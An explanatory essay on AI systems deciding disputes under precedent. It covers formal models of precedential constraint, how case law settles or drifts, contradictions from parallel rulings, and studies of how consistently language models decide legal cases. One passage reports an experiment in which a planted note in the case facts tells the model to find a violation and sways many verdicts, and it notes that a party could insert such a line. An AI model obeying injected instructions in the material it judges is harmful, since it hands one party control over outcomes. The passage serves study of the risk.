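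| Factors in the new dispute | Who may win | Reasons the rule bars |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, d | Only the seller | d |
| a, d, e | Only the buyer | a |
| a, d | Either side | None |
| a, b, d, e | Either side | a alone, d alone |

The top two rows may be surprising because they show that two contradictory precedents don't cancel out. Canavotto explains why with a tax example. Mr. A moved abroad and had a permanent job there, but he failed to change his tax residence because he had spent only one month there. Mrs. B had also spent only one month abroad, yet she succeeded because of her permanent job. The two rulings contradict each other. Mr. C now applies with one month abroad, a permanent job there and a house in his home country. He must lose, because his only argument is the job, which was not enough for Mr. A. Mrs. B's success doesn't help him, because she had no house in her home country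 counting against her.

The row for {a, d} is more worrying because the old contradiction applies there in full. A thousand adjudicators could split evenly between buyers and sellers without adding a new inconsistency. Canavotto's rule stops a contradiction from spreading, but it does not remove the contradiction or tell an adjudicator how to weigh the conflicting precedents when either side may win.

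It also gives a lot of power to whoever decides first. If the adjudicator decides the station dispute for the buyer because of d and e, the next seller with the same four factors must lose. If another adjudicator had decided a case with the same facts for the seller an hour earlier, because of a and b, the next seller would have to win.

Canavotto proves that the rule never bars every possible decision, however many contradictions the case base contains. The court can always decide for at least one side on that side's fullest reason, the one that cites every factor the side has in the new dispute. Suppose the rule bars a decision for the buyer even on the buyer's fullest reason. Then in some precedent the seller won for a reason that is also present in the new dispute, although the buyer had at least all the factors it has now. That precedent already ranks everything the buyer now has below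 the seller's fullest reason. Deciding for the seller on that reason therefore adds no ranking that the case base lacked, so it cannot add a contradiction.

The adjudicator therefore never has to decide for both sides at once, however badly earlier adjudicators have contradicted one another. Canavotto also shows that the number of comparisons needed to check a decision grows with the number of cases, not exponentially with the number of factors.

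### Two readings of one file

These models start from cases that somebody has already coded as factors. Mullins observes that the facts and the ratio are "exogenously fixed", meaning that they come from outside the models, which leave no room to argue about them. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) illustrates the coding step with a trade-secret dispute. The employee knew that the information was confidential, but the company had no security measures and had waived its confidentiality agreement. These facts become three factors, one for the company and two for the employee.

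The station file is harder. The seller's agent asked whether the buyer knew of anything affecting the land's value. One adjudicator treats that as a direct question and records {a, b, d, e}. Another thinks the question was too general to count and records {b, d, e}. The first adjudicator decides for the seller because of a and b, and the second decides for the buyer because of d.

The two adjudicators have decided the same file in opposite ways, yet a case base containing only these two cases is consistent. One adjudicator found for the seller because of a and b together. The other never recorded a, and ranked only b below d. No pair of reasons conflicts, so a program that compared the records would report no problem.

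The program can also raise false alarms, reporting contradictions that aren't real. Suppose one approval was printed on a newspaper's front page, while another appears only on page 340 of a town's minutes. Adjudicators record both as public, with the factor d. If the buyer wins the newspaper case because of d and the seller wins the other because of a, the program reports a contradiction, though any lawyer could point out that the first approval was much easier to find. Missed contradictions seem worse, because a false alarm at least leads somebody to look at the two files.

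Little is known about how often AI systems would extract different factors from the same real file. Zhang and Ashley had one language model write thousands of short trade-secret passages and had others check which factors they contained. A human audit confirmed the labels on 217 of 220 passages (98.6%). But each passage was two to four sentences long and built around a single factor, and the researchers kept only those in which the checking models had found the intended factor. A simple classifier using only words and word pairs could also tell the passages apart almost perfectly. Real files contain several factors, and the parties dispute some of them.

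Even very accurate reading might not be enough. Suppose two adjudicators each read a file with four factors, and each has a 98.6% chance of getting any one factor right. If their errors were independent, at least one of the eight readings would be wrong in about one file in nine. Copies of the same model would disagree less often because they would tend to make the same mistakes, but comparing their records would not reveal the mistakes they shared.

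Some evidence comes from real rulings. *The Judge Variable* (2025) used a language model to extract the outcomes of child-custody appeals. Across four runs, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.89 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Human annotators scored 0.89. The paper concludes that the model extracts outcomes comparably to human experts, which seems fair. Still, the runs differed, and it is probably easier to tell from a ruling who received custody than whether a fact was public enough to count.

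The models also assume that everyone knows which side a factor favours. Here, the fact that the seller had its own agent (e) favours the buyer, because the agent could have searched the minutes. But a seller might reply that its agent asked, as a careful agent should. If one adjudicator records e as favouring the buyer and another as favouring the seller, their rankings can no longer be compared.

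When a factor such as b is missing from a record, the fact may have been unimportant, or nobody may have checked for it. Prakken (2021), in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*, shows that this difference never affects what the result model requires but can affect what the reason model requires. Suppose Case 1 is the only precedent and a new dispute has the factors {a, d}. The seller must win, because Case 1 rested on a alone. Now suppose the form has a ticked box for "the fact was unimportant", and the institution counts the tick as a factor for the buyer. The buyer may then win, because that factor was not weighed in Case 1.

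Mullins warns against treating every absence of a factor as a factor for the other side, because a defendant gets no credit for not having bribed anyone. Prakken reports Horty's suggestion to decide separately for each factor whether its absence should count. With AI adjudicators, whoever designs the form for recording factors would therefore be settling some points of law.

### Intermediate questions and matters of degree

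Before deciding a case, judges usually settle some narrower questions, such as whether the seller could easily have found out about the station. *Rule-based Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2026) adopts Canavotto and Horty's version of the reason model, which includes these steps. Base factors support or oppose intermediate factors, which support one side on the main issue. The adjudicator answers the narrower questions first and gives a reason for each answer. Each answer can be consistent or inconsistent with earlier answers to the same question.

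This catches contradictions that a flat list of factors would miss. Suppose the approval was public but nobody could search the minutes electronically. One adjudicator holds that the seller could not easily have found out, and decides for the seller. Another holds that the seller could easily have found out because the minutes were public, but still decides for the seller because the seller asked directly. Both sellers won, so neither ruling ranks a buyer's reason above a seller's on the main issue. But the adjudicators disagree on the intermediate question of whether being public outweighs being hard to search, and that question could decide the case of the next seller, who never asked.

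Other facts vary in degree. A station might raise the price of the plot by 5% or by 50%, but factor b is either present or absent. Researchers in AI and law call a feature with a range of values a dimension. Prakken also uses a dispute about tax residence, in which a longer stay abroad and a larger share of income earned there both favour finding that the taxpayer has moved. Suppose a court finds that someone who spent 30 months abroad and earned 60% of their income there has moved, and adds that 12 months would have been enough at that share. The next taxpayer spent 24 months abroad and earned 75% there. Under the result model, the court may rule either way, because 24 months is less than 30. Under a version of the reason model that Prakken defines, it must find that the taxpayer has moved, because both figures meet the earlier court's stated standard.

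When Horty first added dimensions to the reason model, it turned out to require no more than the result model, and he proposed a repair in *Modifying the reason model* (2020). Prakken's version has the advantage that people need to agree only on which direction favours which side. Two adjudicators can accept that a larger price rise makes the buyer's silence worse without agreeing on whether 5% is important. However, every case must have a value on every dimension, which Prakken calls a limitation. Two adjudicators who would both have recorded the station as important might put the price rise at 20% and 35%, and that difference could decide a later dispute.

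## Does deciding case by case settle into stable rules?

A case base can be consistent on any given day without its rules ever settling. Many lawyers and economists have still expected case law to settle, on the theory that people challenge bad rules more often than good ones and later judges learn from earlier mistakes. AI adjudicators could decide as many cases on a topic in minutes as human judges decide in a century. That speed would bring the law to good rules sooner if the theory is right, but if it's wrong, the rules would mostly just change faster without settling.

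### Adding a fact or replacing the rule

*The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2007) models appeal judges who have their own policy preferences and can, with some effort, distinguish precedents. In the model, these judges move the law away from the best rule, but their disagreements also help the law develop.

The dog-bite example in their companion paper on overruling shows how this can happen. An owner lets a dog off the leash, the dog bites someone, and judges must decide when owners are liable. Suppose two facts matter, the dog's aggressiveness and how crowded the street was, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A leash is worth the trouble when the two add up to at least 1. (Crowding, which courts can verify, replaces a quantity in the companion paper that they cannot.) The first judge looks only at aggressiveness and holds owners liable if the dog scores above 0.5. If all combinations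 are equally likely, that rule is wrong in 25% of cases, and no other cut-off on aggressiveness alone does better.

A later judge who distinguishes this precedent keeps the rule but makes an exception for aggressive dogs on quiet streets. If "quiet" means a crowding score below 0.25, the error rate falls to about 19%. A judge who favours owners might stretch the exception to 0.4, and the error rate would be 21%, still lower than under the original rule. Although that judge was biased, the exception brought a relevant fact into the law. Another judge can then add the matching exception for placid dogs in crowds, which lowers the error rate to 12.5% if the cut-offs are well chosen.

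The improvement depends on the new fact being relevant. An exception for owners whose surnames begin with M would only add mistakes, since most owners of aggressive dogs should have used a leash.

Overruling works differently. In Gennaioli and Shleifer's *Overruling and the instability of law* (2007), a judge can discard the old cut-off and choose another, but cannot add a fact. Some judges are unbiased, some favour owners and some favour victims. Changing the law costs a judge k, which stands for the extra writing, the work of persuading colleagues and the risk of criticism. If T is the current cut-off and T* is the one the judge would prefer, the judge overrules when

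(T − T*)² ≥ 2k.

Suppose the three kinds of judge prefer cut-offs of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25, in that order. If k is above 0.125, nobody overrules, so the first judge's rule lasts forever. If k is between about 0.03 and 0.125, judges who favour owners and judges who favour victims keep overruling each other, unless an unbiased judge happened to decide first. Below about 0.03, all three overrule one another and the law never settles. Widening the gap between the judges' views has the same effect as lowering k.

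This movement does not improve the law on average. A cut-off of 0.5 still gets 25% of cases wrong, and each of the other two cut-offs gets about 31% wrong. If the three kinds of judge are equally common, the long-run average is about 29% whether overruling takes no effort or is impossible, because a biased judge is as ready to discard a good rule as an unbiased judge is to discard a bad one. Gennaioli and Shleifer point out that a stable rule may then be preferable because people can predict it. However, they find that the law does settle on the best rule if unbiased judges can overrule more easily than the others and views are not too far apart.

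Both models describe human judges and leave out a lot, including what happens when a judge can choose between distinguishing and overruling. But some of their quantities would clearly change with AI adjudicators. The cost k consists mostly of human effort and embarrassment, so it would be close to zero unless someone raised it artificially. Copies of one AI model might hardly disagree, which would keep the law stable at whatever cut-off they shared, good or bad, and give them little reason to refine one another's rules. AI models from several companies could disagree a good deal, and with k near zero, even small disagreements would keep the rules changing.

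Cheap litigation would push the same way. Older theories held that bad rules attract more lawsuits and so get replaced. Gennaioli and Shleifer reply that litigants also appeal against good rules when they know that the court is sympathetic to them. In their model, a dispute goes to appeal when

(p₁ − p₂)D > 2X,

where D is the sum at stake, X is each side's cost, p₁ is the chance of a change in the law as estimated by the side that wants it, and p₂ is the other side's estimate of the same chance. With $10,000 at stake and costs of $4,000 each, the two estimates must differ by more than 80 percentage points. If an AI system cut the cost to $50, a difference of just over one point would do. Once appeals are that easy to trigger, the model gives the same result as free overruling, which is the most volatile case.

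### The dispute that happens to come first

Even adjudicators who agree on everything can end up with different rules if disputes reach them in a different order. Suppose they all think a buyer may stay silent about a railway approval reported on a newspaper's front page, but must answer a direct question about one recorded on page 340 of a town's minutes.

The order in which the two cases arrive leads to opposite rules, even though the disputes and everyone's opinions about them are the same. If the buried approval case comes first, the adjudicator rules for the seller because a direct question outweighs the fact that the information was public. That precedent then requires a ruling for the seller in the newspaper case, although everyone would have preferred the buyer to win. If the newspaper case comes first, the buyer wins because the information was public, and under that precedent the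 seller in the buried approval case loses, despite having had no chance of finding page 340.

An adjudicator who can distinguish a new case from earlier ones would escape the influence of whichever cases happened to come first by adding a new factor for facts that are hard to find, but one who must choose from a fixed list of factors could not. So although a standard form for recording cases makes contradictions easier to detect, it might also make the influence of those first cases harder to undo.

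Social scientists call this path dependence. In *Path Dependence in the Law*, Hathaway identifies three kinds in the common law. One is increasing returns, where each decision makes similar ones more likely. Another resembles biological evolution, with bursts of change that history still constrains. The third is sequencing, where the outcome depends on the order in which decision-makers consider competing alternatives, as in the example from page 340. She concludes that courts should consider relaxing stare decisis where path dependence is likely to be especially harmful.

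Precedent can also hide the need for change. *The Path Dependence of the Law* argues that judges who see nothing new in a case have less need to justify the result, and so are less likely to notice that conditions have changed. Suppose most towns make their minutes searchable next year. An adjudicator that matches each file to an old precedent about unsearchable minutes could apply it thousands more times before anyone asks whether the reason for it still holds.

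In a human court, chance and the lawyers' choices largely determine which case comes first. With AI adjudicators, the order might depend on which server was free. A company that expects thousands of disputes on some point could also rush its most sympathetic case through before anyone else files.

### Thirty-five years of the economic loss rule

Theory leaves open whether real case law settles into stable rules. The main test on human courts, *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (Niblett, Posner and Shleifer, 2010), followed one American doctrine through the state appeal courts from 1970 to 2005.

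Under the economic loss rule, a person who has lost only money generally cannot sue for negligence and must rely on a contract. For example, if a builder installs windows badly and rain comes in, the owner cannot sue in negligence for the cost of refitting them unless the water also damages other property, such as furniture. The ALI Adviser's *Torts*, a page of the American Law Institute's blog, calls the rule's emergence the most important development of the past generation in American tort law, the law of civil wrongs.

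Niblett and colleagues searched a legal database for state appeals in construction cases where the rule came up. They split appeals that involved separate disputes, which gave 461 observations, and recorded whether the court applied the rule or made an exception in each. They divided the exceptions into those that the vast majority of states recognise, such as fraud, and "idiosyncratic" ones that other courts had rejected. If the law was settling, courts should have stopped making the idiosyncratic exceptions.

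Idiosyncratic exceptions to the rule declined for about 25 years, to only about 10% of cases by the mid-1990s. The paper notes that a version written ten years earlier would have reported that the law had converged. Then these exceptions became more common again. Over the whole period, courts applied the rule in about 63% of cases, a generally recognised exception in 25% and an idiosyncratic one in 12%. The late rise falls short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (t = 1.83 for 1995–2005). It is somewhat clearer if one also counts cases where a court accepted an idiosyncratic exception in principle but found that the facts did not fit it (t = 2.01).

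For every decision that used an idiosyncratic exception, there was another with similar facts in which a court had applied the rule. Colorado courts, for example, held that builders owe homeowners a duty independent of the contract, but courts in neighbouring Utah disagreed. Most of these conflicts were between states, whose courts do not bind each other, so they are not contradictions within a single case base. Some occurred within a state, as when an early Illinois decision held an architect liable to home buyers in circumstances where most Illinois decisions applied the rule. These conflicts are the closest thing to evidence from human courts on what happens when separate adjudicators decide the same question without having to agree.

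None of the explanations tested, including how judges are chosen, their politics and local economic growth, accounted for the differences between states. A US Supreme Court decision in 1986 strongly endorsed the rule, but it did not bind the states on this question and had no visible effect on how fast they converged. As courts closed off ordinary negligence claims, lawyers adapted by bringing more claims of fraud and negligent misrepresentation. This explains some of the growth in recognised exceptions, but not the growth in idiosyncratic ones.

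Niblett and colleagues conclude that the law did not settle mainly because courts kept distinguishing earlier cases to create exceptions that other courts rejected. This seems to conflict with the dog-bite example, in which distinguishing improves the law (Shleifer is an author of all three papers). The two can be at least partly reconciled, because in the theory distinguishing helps by introducing new relevant facts, whereas the late rise in this sample came from courts adopting exceptions that other courts had already considered and rejected. The theory also implies only that the law improves on average, which it could do without ever settling.

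One doctrine is enough to refute the claim that commercial case law always settles, but not to show how often it does. The economic loss rule was also a hard test because it lies on the disputed border between contract and tort, and the authors expect less controversial doctrines to converge faster. The database search missed many early cases that never mentioned the rule by name. The law also changed after 2005. The study had counted an architect's duty to a general contractor among the recognised exceptions, but SCOTXblog's *The economic loss rule in Texas is more restrictive than the Restatement* reports a Texas Supreme Court ruling that a contractor cannot recover purely economic losses from an architect hired by the project's owner.

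The most encouraging finding for a high-volume system is that states with more of these cases used idiosyncratic exceptions less often. In states with more than ten cases, the first ten were significantly more likely than later ones to contain such an exception. AI adjudicators making a million decisions a day would issue 461 in about 40 seconds, so they could gain that kind of experience very quickly. But four of the five busiest states still used an idiosyncratic exception in the last six years of the sample. Later judges in those states could also read the earlier decisions before making their own, which AI adjudicators working in the same 40 seconds might not be able to do.

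### Two rulings at the same moment

Suppose no precedent yet establishes how to weigh the four facts of the station dispute against one another. At 10:02 one AI adjudicator decides such a dispute for the seller, because the seller asked directly and the fact was important. At 10:03 another decides a dispute with the same four facts for the buyer, because the approval was public and the seller had its own agent. Neither ruling has been published yet, so each adjudicator checks its ruling against the existing case base and correctly finds no conflict. Once both rulings are published, the case base contains a contradiction.

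The test for contradiction works correctly here. Each of the two new rulings is consistent with the case base, but adding both makes the case base inconsistent. Database engineers have long dealt with a similar fault called write skew. Two programs read the same old records and each makes a change that is valid on its own, but together the changes break a rule that both programs checked. Human appeal courts seldom face this problem because few of them decide the same new point in the same week.

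Nobody has measured how many contradictions would arise this way, so the following figures are assumptions chosen for illustration. If the system makes one million decisions a day and publishes them in a batch at the end of each hour, each batch contains about 41,700 decisions made without access to the others. A group of n decisions contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so each batch contains about 870 million pairs. If one pair in ten million conflicts, there would be about 87 contradictions an hour, or roughly 2,100 a day.

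Publishing more often reduces the number, as the table shows.

| Time between batches | Decisions in a batch | Pairs in a batch | Contradictions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 41,700 | 870 million | 87 |
| 10 minutes | 6,900 | 24 million | 14 |
| 1 minute | 690 | 240,000 | 1.4 |
| 1 second | 12 | 67 | 0.02 |

Cutting the interval to a sixtieth reduces contradictions by the same factor. If each decision appeared exactly an hour after it was made, instead of in hourly batches, the average wait would be twice as long, so the figure would be about 174 instead of 87. Volume matters more than delay, because doubling the number of decisions quadruples the number of pairs. At ten thousand decisions a day, hourly batches would produce about one contradiction every five days.

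If rulings are published after one second instead of an hour, people have no time to sample them, remove confidential details or catch obvious errors before anyone has to follow them. Faster publication also doesn't help much if an adjudicator takes five minutes to read a file and write its reasons, because about 3,500 new precedents would appear in that time. The adjudicator would have to check the case base again just before issuing the ruling, and sometimes start over.

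The rate of one pair in ten million is the weakest part of the calculation. Conflicts would be spread unevenly, because two rulings usually have to concern the same issue to conflict. If a government announced a new railway line, 100 nearly identical disputes about silent buyers might arrive within an hour. If 90 adjudicators decided for the seller and 10 for the buyer, that one issue would produce 90 × 10 = 900 contradictory pairs, ten times the hourly total above. All 900 would come from a single disagreement, so the number of contradictory pairs is a poor measure of how many points of law are in doubt.

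Clustering of this kind suggests another remedy, which is to send all disputes on one issue to a single queue and decide them one at a time. Each adjudicator would then see every earlier ruling on its issue, so conflicts within the queue could not arise from bad timing. This would depend on sorting the disputes correctly. If the sorting put 99% of the potentially conflicting pairs in the same queue, the 87 contradictions an hour would fall to slightly under one an hour. But software would have to identify the issue before anyone had decided the case, and many disputes raise more than one issue. The seller might argue both that silence was wrongful and that the buyer's agent had no authority to close the deal, which would put the dispute in two queues.

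Queues are also slow. At five minutes a decision, one queue can handle 288 disputes a day. If 10,000 arrive each day on a popular issue, the backlog grows by more than a month of work every day. A faster version would hold back similar disputes only until the first one is decided, then decide the rest in parallel under that precedent. This would keep most of the speed of parallel decisions, but one ruling would govern every dispute waiting behind it. If the first dispute in line were the one about the newspaper's front page, every seller with an approval buried on page 340 would be bound by the result.

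## Do AI models decide like cases alike?

The number of contradictions a high-volume system would produce depends partly on how often its adjudicators disagree. That rate has so far been an assumption, but researchers have begun to measure it. An AI adjudicator might decide the station dispute differently on a second run, after someone rewords the file, after the institution switches models, or because its search software found different earlier cases. These possibilities need separate tests because they have different remedies. Most of the experiments are small, and few involve real disputes.

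### Running the same file twice

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, used 500 US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. They had OpenAI's o1 model condense each appeal into five paragraphs, giving the facts and the best arguments for each side, and change the names so that other models would not recognise the case. They then put each question to three models, 20 times each, with the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, set to zero. Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. The o1 model, whose temperature they could not lower, did so on 14 of the 50 questions they tried.

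These figures overstate how often two runs would conflict, because a question counts as unstable if even one answer in 20 differs. If a model splits 19 to 1, two runs disagree about 10% of the time, and if it splits 14 to 6, they disagree 42% of the time. More troubling, a legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers found none of the analysis unsound. The model had weighed the same arguments differently, so reading both answers would not show which to discard.

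All these models are now old, and split appeals are among the hardest legal questions. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, tested newer models on requests for refunds, warranty repairs and similar claims, keeping only those that were close calls for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. GPT-5.6 Luna decided 45 of 65 such requests the same way in all six tries. On another set of close calls, repeating the test with nothing changed reversed 14.7% of DeepSeek's decisions. The researchers left randomness on for both models, so an institution that reduced it would presumably see less variation.

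Variation between runs is probably the easiest of the four problems to fix. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest it may come from cloud services spreading calculations over different machines, which can round numbers slightly differently. An institution could avoid much of this by using its own hardware, or it could just keep the first answer. As with freezing the model, though, either fix helps only when the files are identical.

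The variation can also warn that a verdict is fragile. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) gave four models 2,939 everyday moral disputes and nearly 30,000 altered versions of them. When a model answered the original consistently, its verdict usually survived the alterations, and the verdicts that flipped tended to be ones on which it had already wavered. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) argues that because people can measure a model's uncertainty, they can choose when to be sceptical of it. An institution could therefore run every file ten times and send those with mixed verdicts to a person. This would miss every case in which the model is consistently wrong. It would also miss some in which the model wavers, since a model that reaches one verdict 90% of the time gives ten matching answers about 35% of the time.

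### Rewording the file

The parties write much of what an adjudicator reads, so its decisions should not depend on their phrasing. In *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), rewording the question changed between 13.8% and 23.3% of the verdicts that small open models gave on European human-rights cases. With about 30 cases per model, that is four to seven verdicts each. As a control, *Jagged Judges* (2026) repeats the identical prompt, adds a meaningless random string to it, and swaps the order of the two sides' arguments. The resulting changes can serve as a baseline for judging other effects. Without such a baseline, it is unclear how many of the four to seven verdicts changed because of the wording.

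A party might also choose words to manipulate the model. *Cited but Not Consulted* added a fake registry note to the case facts, telling the model to find a violation whatever the facts were. The models returned that verdict in 73.3% to 96.4% of cases. Many of those verdicts would have been the same without the note, but it changed the model's answer in 18.5% to 41.4% of cases. A buying agent could insert a similar line into its message log. Larger models may well resist such instructions better, though an institution would want to test that before relying on it.

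The other text in the prompt can also change a model's decision. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) asked models whether a scenario violated a given rule, showing the rule either alone or within a full set of rules. Depending on the model, answers shifted by a statistically significant amount for between 64.9% and 78.9% of the rules, almost always towards finding fewer violations when the model saw the full set. Many of the largest shifts were on rules about style, such as whether a reply was creative, but some were on rules that set important limits on what an AI system may do. If the same happens with legal rules, a buyer who dodged a direct question would be more likely to win when the adjudicator saw the rule among 200 others than when it saw the rule alone.

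Newer models at least seem less sensitive to wording. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), a paper on using models to find the ordinary meaning of legal terms, cites an experiment in which GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to changes in the prompt. But the model's answers still correlated poorly with people's judgments of what the words meant.

### A new version and a stricter burden of proof

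Different models agree with one another less than one model agrees with itself. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's test, pairs of models gave the same answer 70% to 79% of the time. If the disagreements were evenly spread, they would make outcomes less predictable without favouring either side. The best evidence that they can favour one side comes from a set of consumer disputes.

Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes 99 claims by customers of Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, over unauthorised withdrawals, failed transfers and disputed charges. Randomly chosen members of the public had already decided the claims as jurors on Kleros, a dispute-resolution platform. The researchers gave AI models the same decision rules. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in 3 of the 99 claims, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 14, which was closer to the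 jurors' results. A company free to name the model in its terms of service would therefore have an obvious reason to choose ChatGPT 5.5.

The researchers then ran the same 99 disputes, with the same setup, through the next version, Opus 4.8. It reached the same outcome as Opus 4.7 in 88 of them. Of the 11 outcomes that changed, ten went from the customer to the platform and one went the other way. Customer wins fell from 14 to five, and the platform's win rate rose from 86% to 95%.

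According to the article, Opus 4.8 was stricter than Opus 4.7 about the burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence leaves a fact uncertain. One customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card that had not been used since 2022, and pointed out that Lemon had offered no authentication records to show that the customer had made the payment. Opus 4.7 treated this as a strong initial case of fraud and ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 accepted that Lemon's defence was weak, but held that the customer still had to prove the claim and had not done so. Opus 4.8 also interpreted ambiguous contract terms in the platform's favour, although many legal systems interpret such terms in standard consumer contracts against the company that wrote them.

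Ten of the 11 changes went against customers, who now lose a kind of claim they used to win, for a reason that could be written as a rule. If the changes had split six to five, some customers would have done better and others worse, but customers as a group would have had about the same chance of winning. A legislature that moved the burden of proof would have to publish the new rule and its effective date. A court would explain the change in a judgment, which the losing side could usually appeal. Here the instructions were identical before and after, so comparing them would have shown no change. The stricter rule may be better, but nobody with authority over the disputes chose it.

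The article does not report running either version twice on the same disputes, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs. But such variation would not easily explain why the changes mostly went one way. If the two versions had the same tendencies, each change would be as likely to help the customer as the platform, and 11 changes would split at least ten to one in either direction only about 1% of the time. The comparison covered only 99 disputes at one company. The three authors, Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean, all hold positions at Kleros, which sells decisions by randomly selected panels, and their article recommends panels of AI models.

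At a million similar disputes a day, a net shift of nine in 99 would mean about 91,000 more customers losing each day after the update. A much smaller shift would also matter. In the earlier example, a new version changes only 2% of outcomes. If three-quarters of those changes favoured the same side, that side would gain a net 10,000 wins a day, but a test on 99 disputes would probably find only about two changes, too few to reveal the shift. Re-running around 1,500 old disputes would detect a shift of that size about 80% of the time, which seems like little work for a precaution before switching versions.

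An update can have such effects without changing anything a model has learned about the law. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) told five models to use particular methods of interpretation, such as reading a rule broadly or narrowly. Both of those instructions flipped a large share of judgments in every model compared with no instruction. A version that reads rules slightly more literally by default could therefore apply different law, even with the same knowledge of statutes and cases.

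### What earlier cases do to a decision

Showing the adjudicator earlier decisions should reduce all this variation if models follow them. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o follows precedent, using an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. In a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case, the defendant was portrayed either sympathetically or not, and the lower court's decision either agreed with precedent or conflicted with it. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, while sympathy did not. Law students had responded in the same way, but the judges had been swayed by sympathy rather than precedent.

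*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted and Posner and Saran edited, describes their attempts to make the model behave more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and even told it to consider sympathy. It sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. This is mostly good for a system of precedent, since an adjudicator that ignores irrelevant facts is more likely to treat like cases alike.

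The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on a 2026 lecture in which Posner described a second experiment. Human judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes, while the models applied the governing rules consistently and without error. This result contrasts sharply with the instability on split appeals, most likely because the rules settled this question.

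In practice, search software would usually give an adjudicator several earlier cases of varying relevance. Yao and colleagues studied this with three past cases at a time, changing either the recorded outcomes or the facts. In one example, a customer asks for a refund on a game bought nine days earlier and played for three hours, because an update has removed the online mode that the store advertised. The policy guarantees refunds only for games bought within the last 14 days and played for under two hours, and leaves other requests to discretion. The researchers showed DeepSeek three similar past requests, including one for the same game bought 200 days earlier and played for 120 hours. DeepSeek refused the refund all six times when the record showed that the three requests had been refused, and granted it all six times when the researchers changed those outcomes to approvals.

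The table gives DeepSeek's approval rates over 65 close-call requests. Without any past cases, it approved 55.1%.

| Recorded outcome of the three past cases | Facts of past cases support approval | Facts of past cases support denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Denied | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded outcomes from denial to approval raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 41.7 points, averaged over the two columns. The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. With no outcomes shown, DeepSeek approved the new request 26.2 points less often when the past cases deserved approval than when they deserved denial. For Luna, the recorded outcomes raised the approval rate by 32.7 points and the facts lowered it by 21.0. Claude Haiku 5.5 was tested only for the effect of recorded outcomes, and only on invented policies, and its approval rate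 moved by 30.9 points.

Part of this may be sound legal reasoning, although Yao and colleagues do not present it that way. Under the a fortiori constraint, a request must succeed if a weaker one has succeeded, and must fail if a stronger one has failed. If a customer with 120 hours of play got a refund, one with three hours and the same complaint should get one too. These two situations roughly match the top right and bottom left of the table, which had the highest and lowest approval rates. Assuming that the past cases really were weaker or stronger in every relevant respect, a model that followed the constraint strictly would have approved 100% and 0% of requests instead of 73.6% and 5.6%, but its approval rates would have moved in the same directions.

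The constraint cannot explain the rest of the table. When the recorded outcomes matched the facts, the past cases did not require a particular result, because a stronger request had succeeded or a weaker one had failed. Yet DeepSeek approved fewer requests in both situations than it did with no past cases. The result in the middle row is also hard to defend, since a case with no recorded outcome is not a precedent.

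The result in the middle row may occur because strong past cases help the model identify what the new request lacks, or because they raise its standard for approval. If the comparison were making decisions more accurate, it should have lowered approval mainly for requests that deserved denial. Three human annotators judged 40 of the requests from the written policy alone. Approval fell by about 25 points for the requests they would have approved and 23 points for those they would have denied, so the comparison made some decisions worse.

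The effect of the recorded outcomes depended heavily on how similar the past cases were to the request. The three cases were near-copies of the request, with a few details changed. When the researchers instead used near-copies of a different request under the same policy, changing the outcomes moved approval by only 9 points, and the uncertainty range included zero. Changing the facts still moved approval by 22 points in the opposite direction. With loosely related precedents, the model seems to be influenced by the wrong part of the case. This might matter less in a case base of forty million decisions, where search software could often find a near-copy. Allowing DeepSeek to reason before answering reduced the effect of the outcomes from 55 to 38 points on the invented policies.

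Models that follow recorded outcomes also follow mistaken ones. When the researchers reversed the quarter of outcomes that the search ranked highest in a store of past cases, decisions moved about 40 points toward the errors. They then had a model decide each past case again from its facts and showed the new outcome instead of the recorded one. This check cut the shift to between 5 and 10 points, but in a test with outcomes reversed at random, it fell short of its target on the measure they had chosen in advance. A system of precedent could not use this check routinely, because an adjudicator that replaces old outcomes with what a model would decide today is no longer bound by them.

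### How consistent are human judges?

Human judges' consistency is a useful baseline for these results. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, on whether to release someone on a personal bond, which requires no upfront payment. No two magistrates heard the same case, so the researchers compared cases with similar recorded facts, giving more weight to important facts such as age and type of offence. Most magistrates decided their own similar cases the same way 60% to 80% of the time, and the overall figure was 76%. Two different magistrates agreed on similar cases only about 55% of the time.

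The study treats 50% as the result of random guessing, which would be right if the magistrates granted and refused personal bonds equally often. They refused them in 82.5% of cases, so two rulings drawn at random from all the data would match about 71% of the time. Unless the researchers balanced the sample, the 76% is less impressive than it looks. The researchers had also removed about 18% of the cases because no simple model of the magistrate's behaviour could predict the ruling, which probably raised the figure further.

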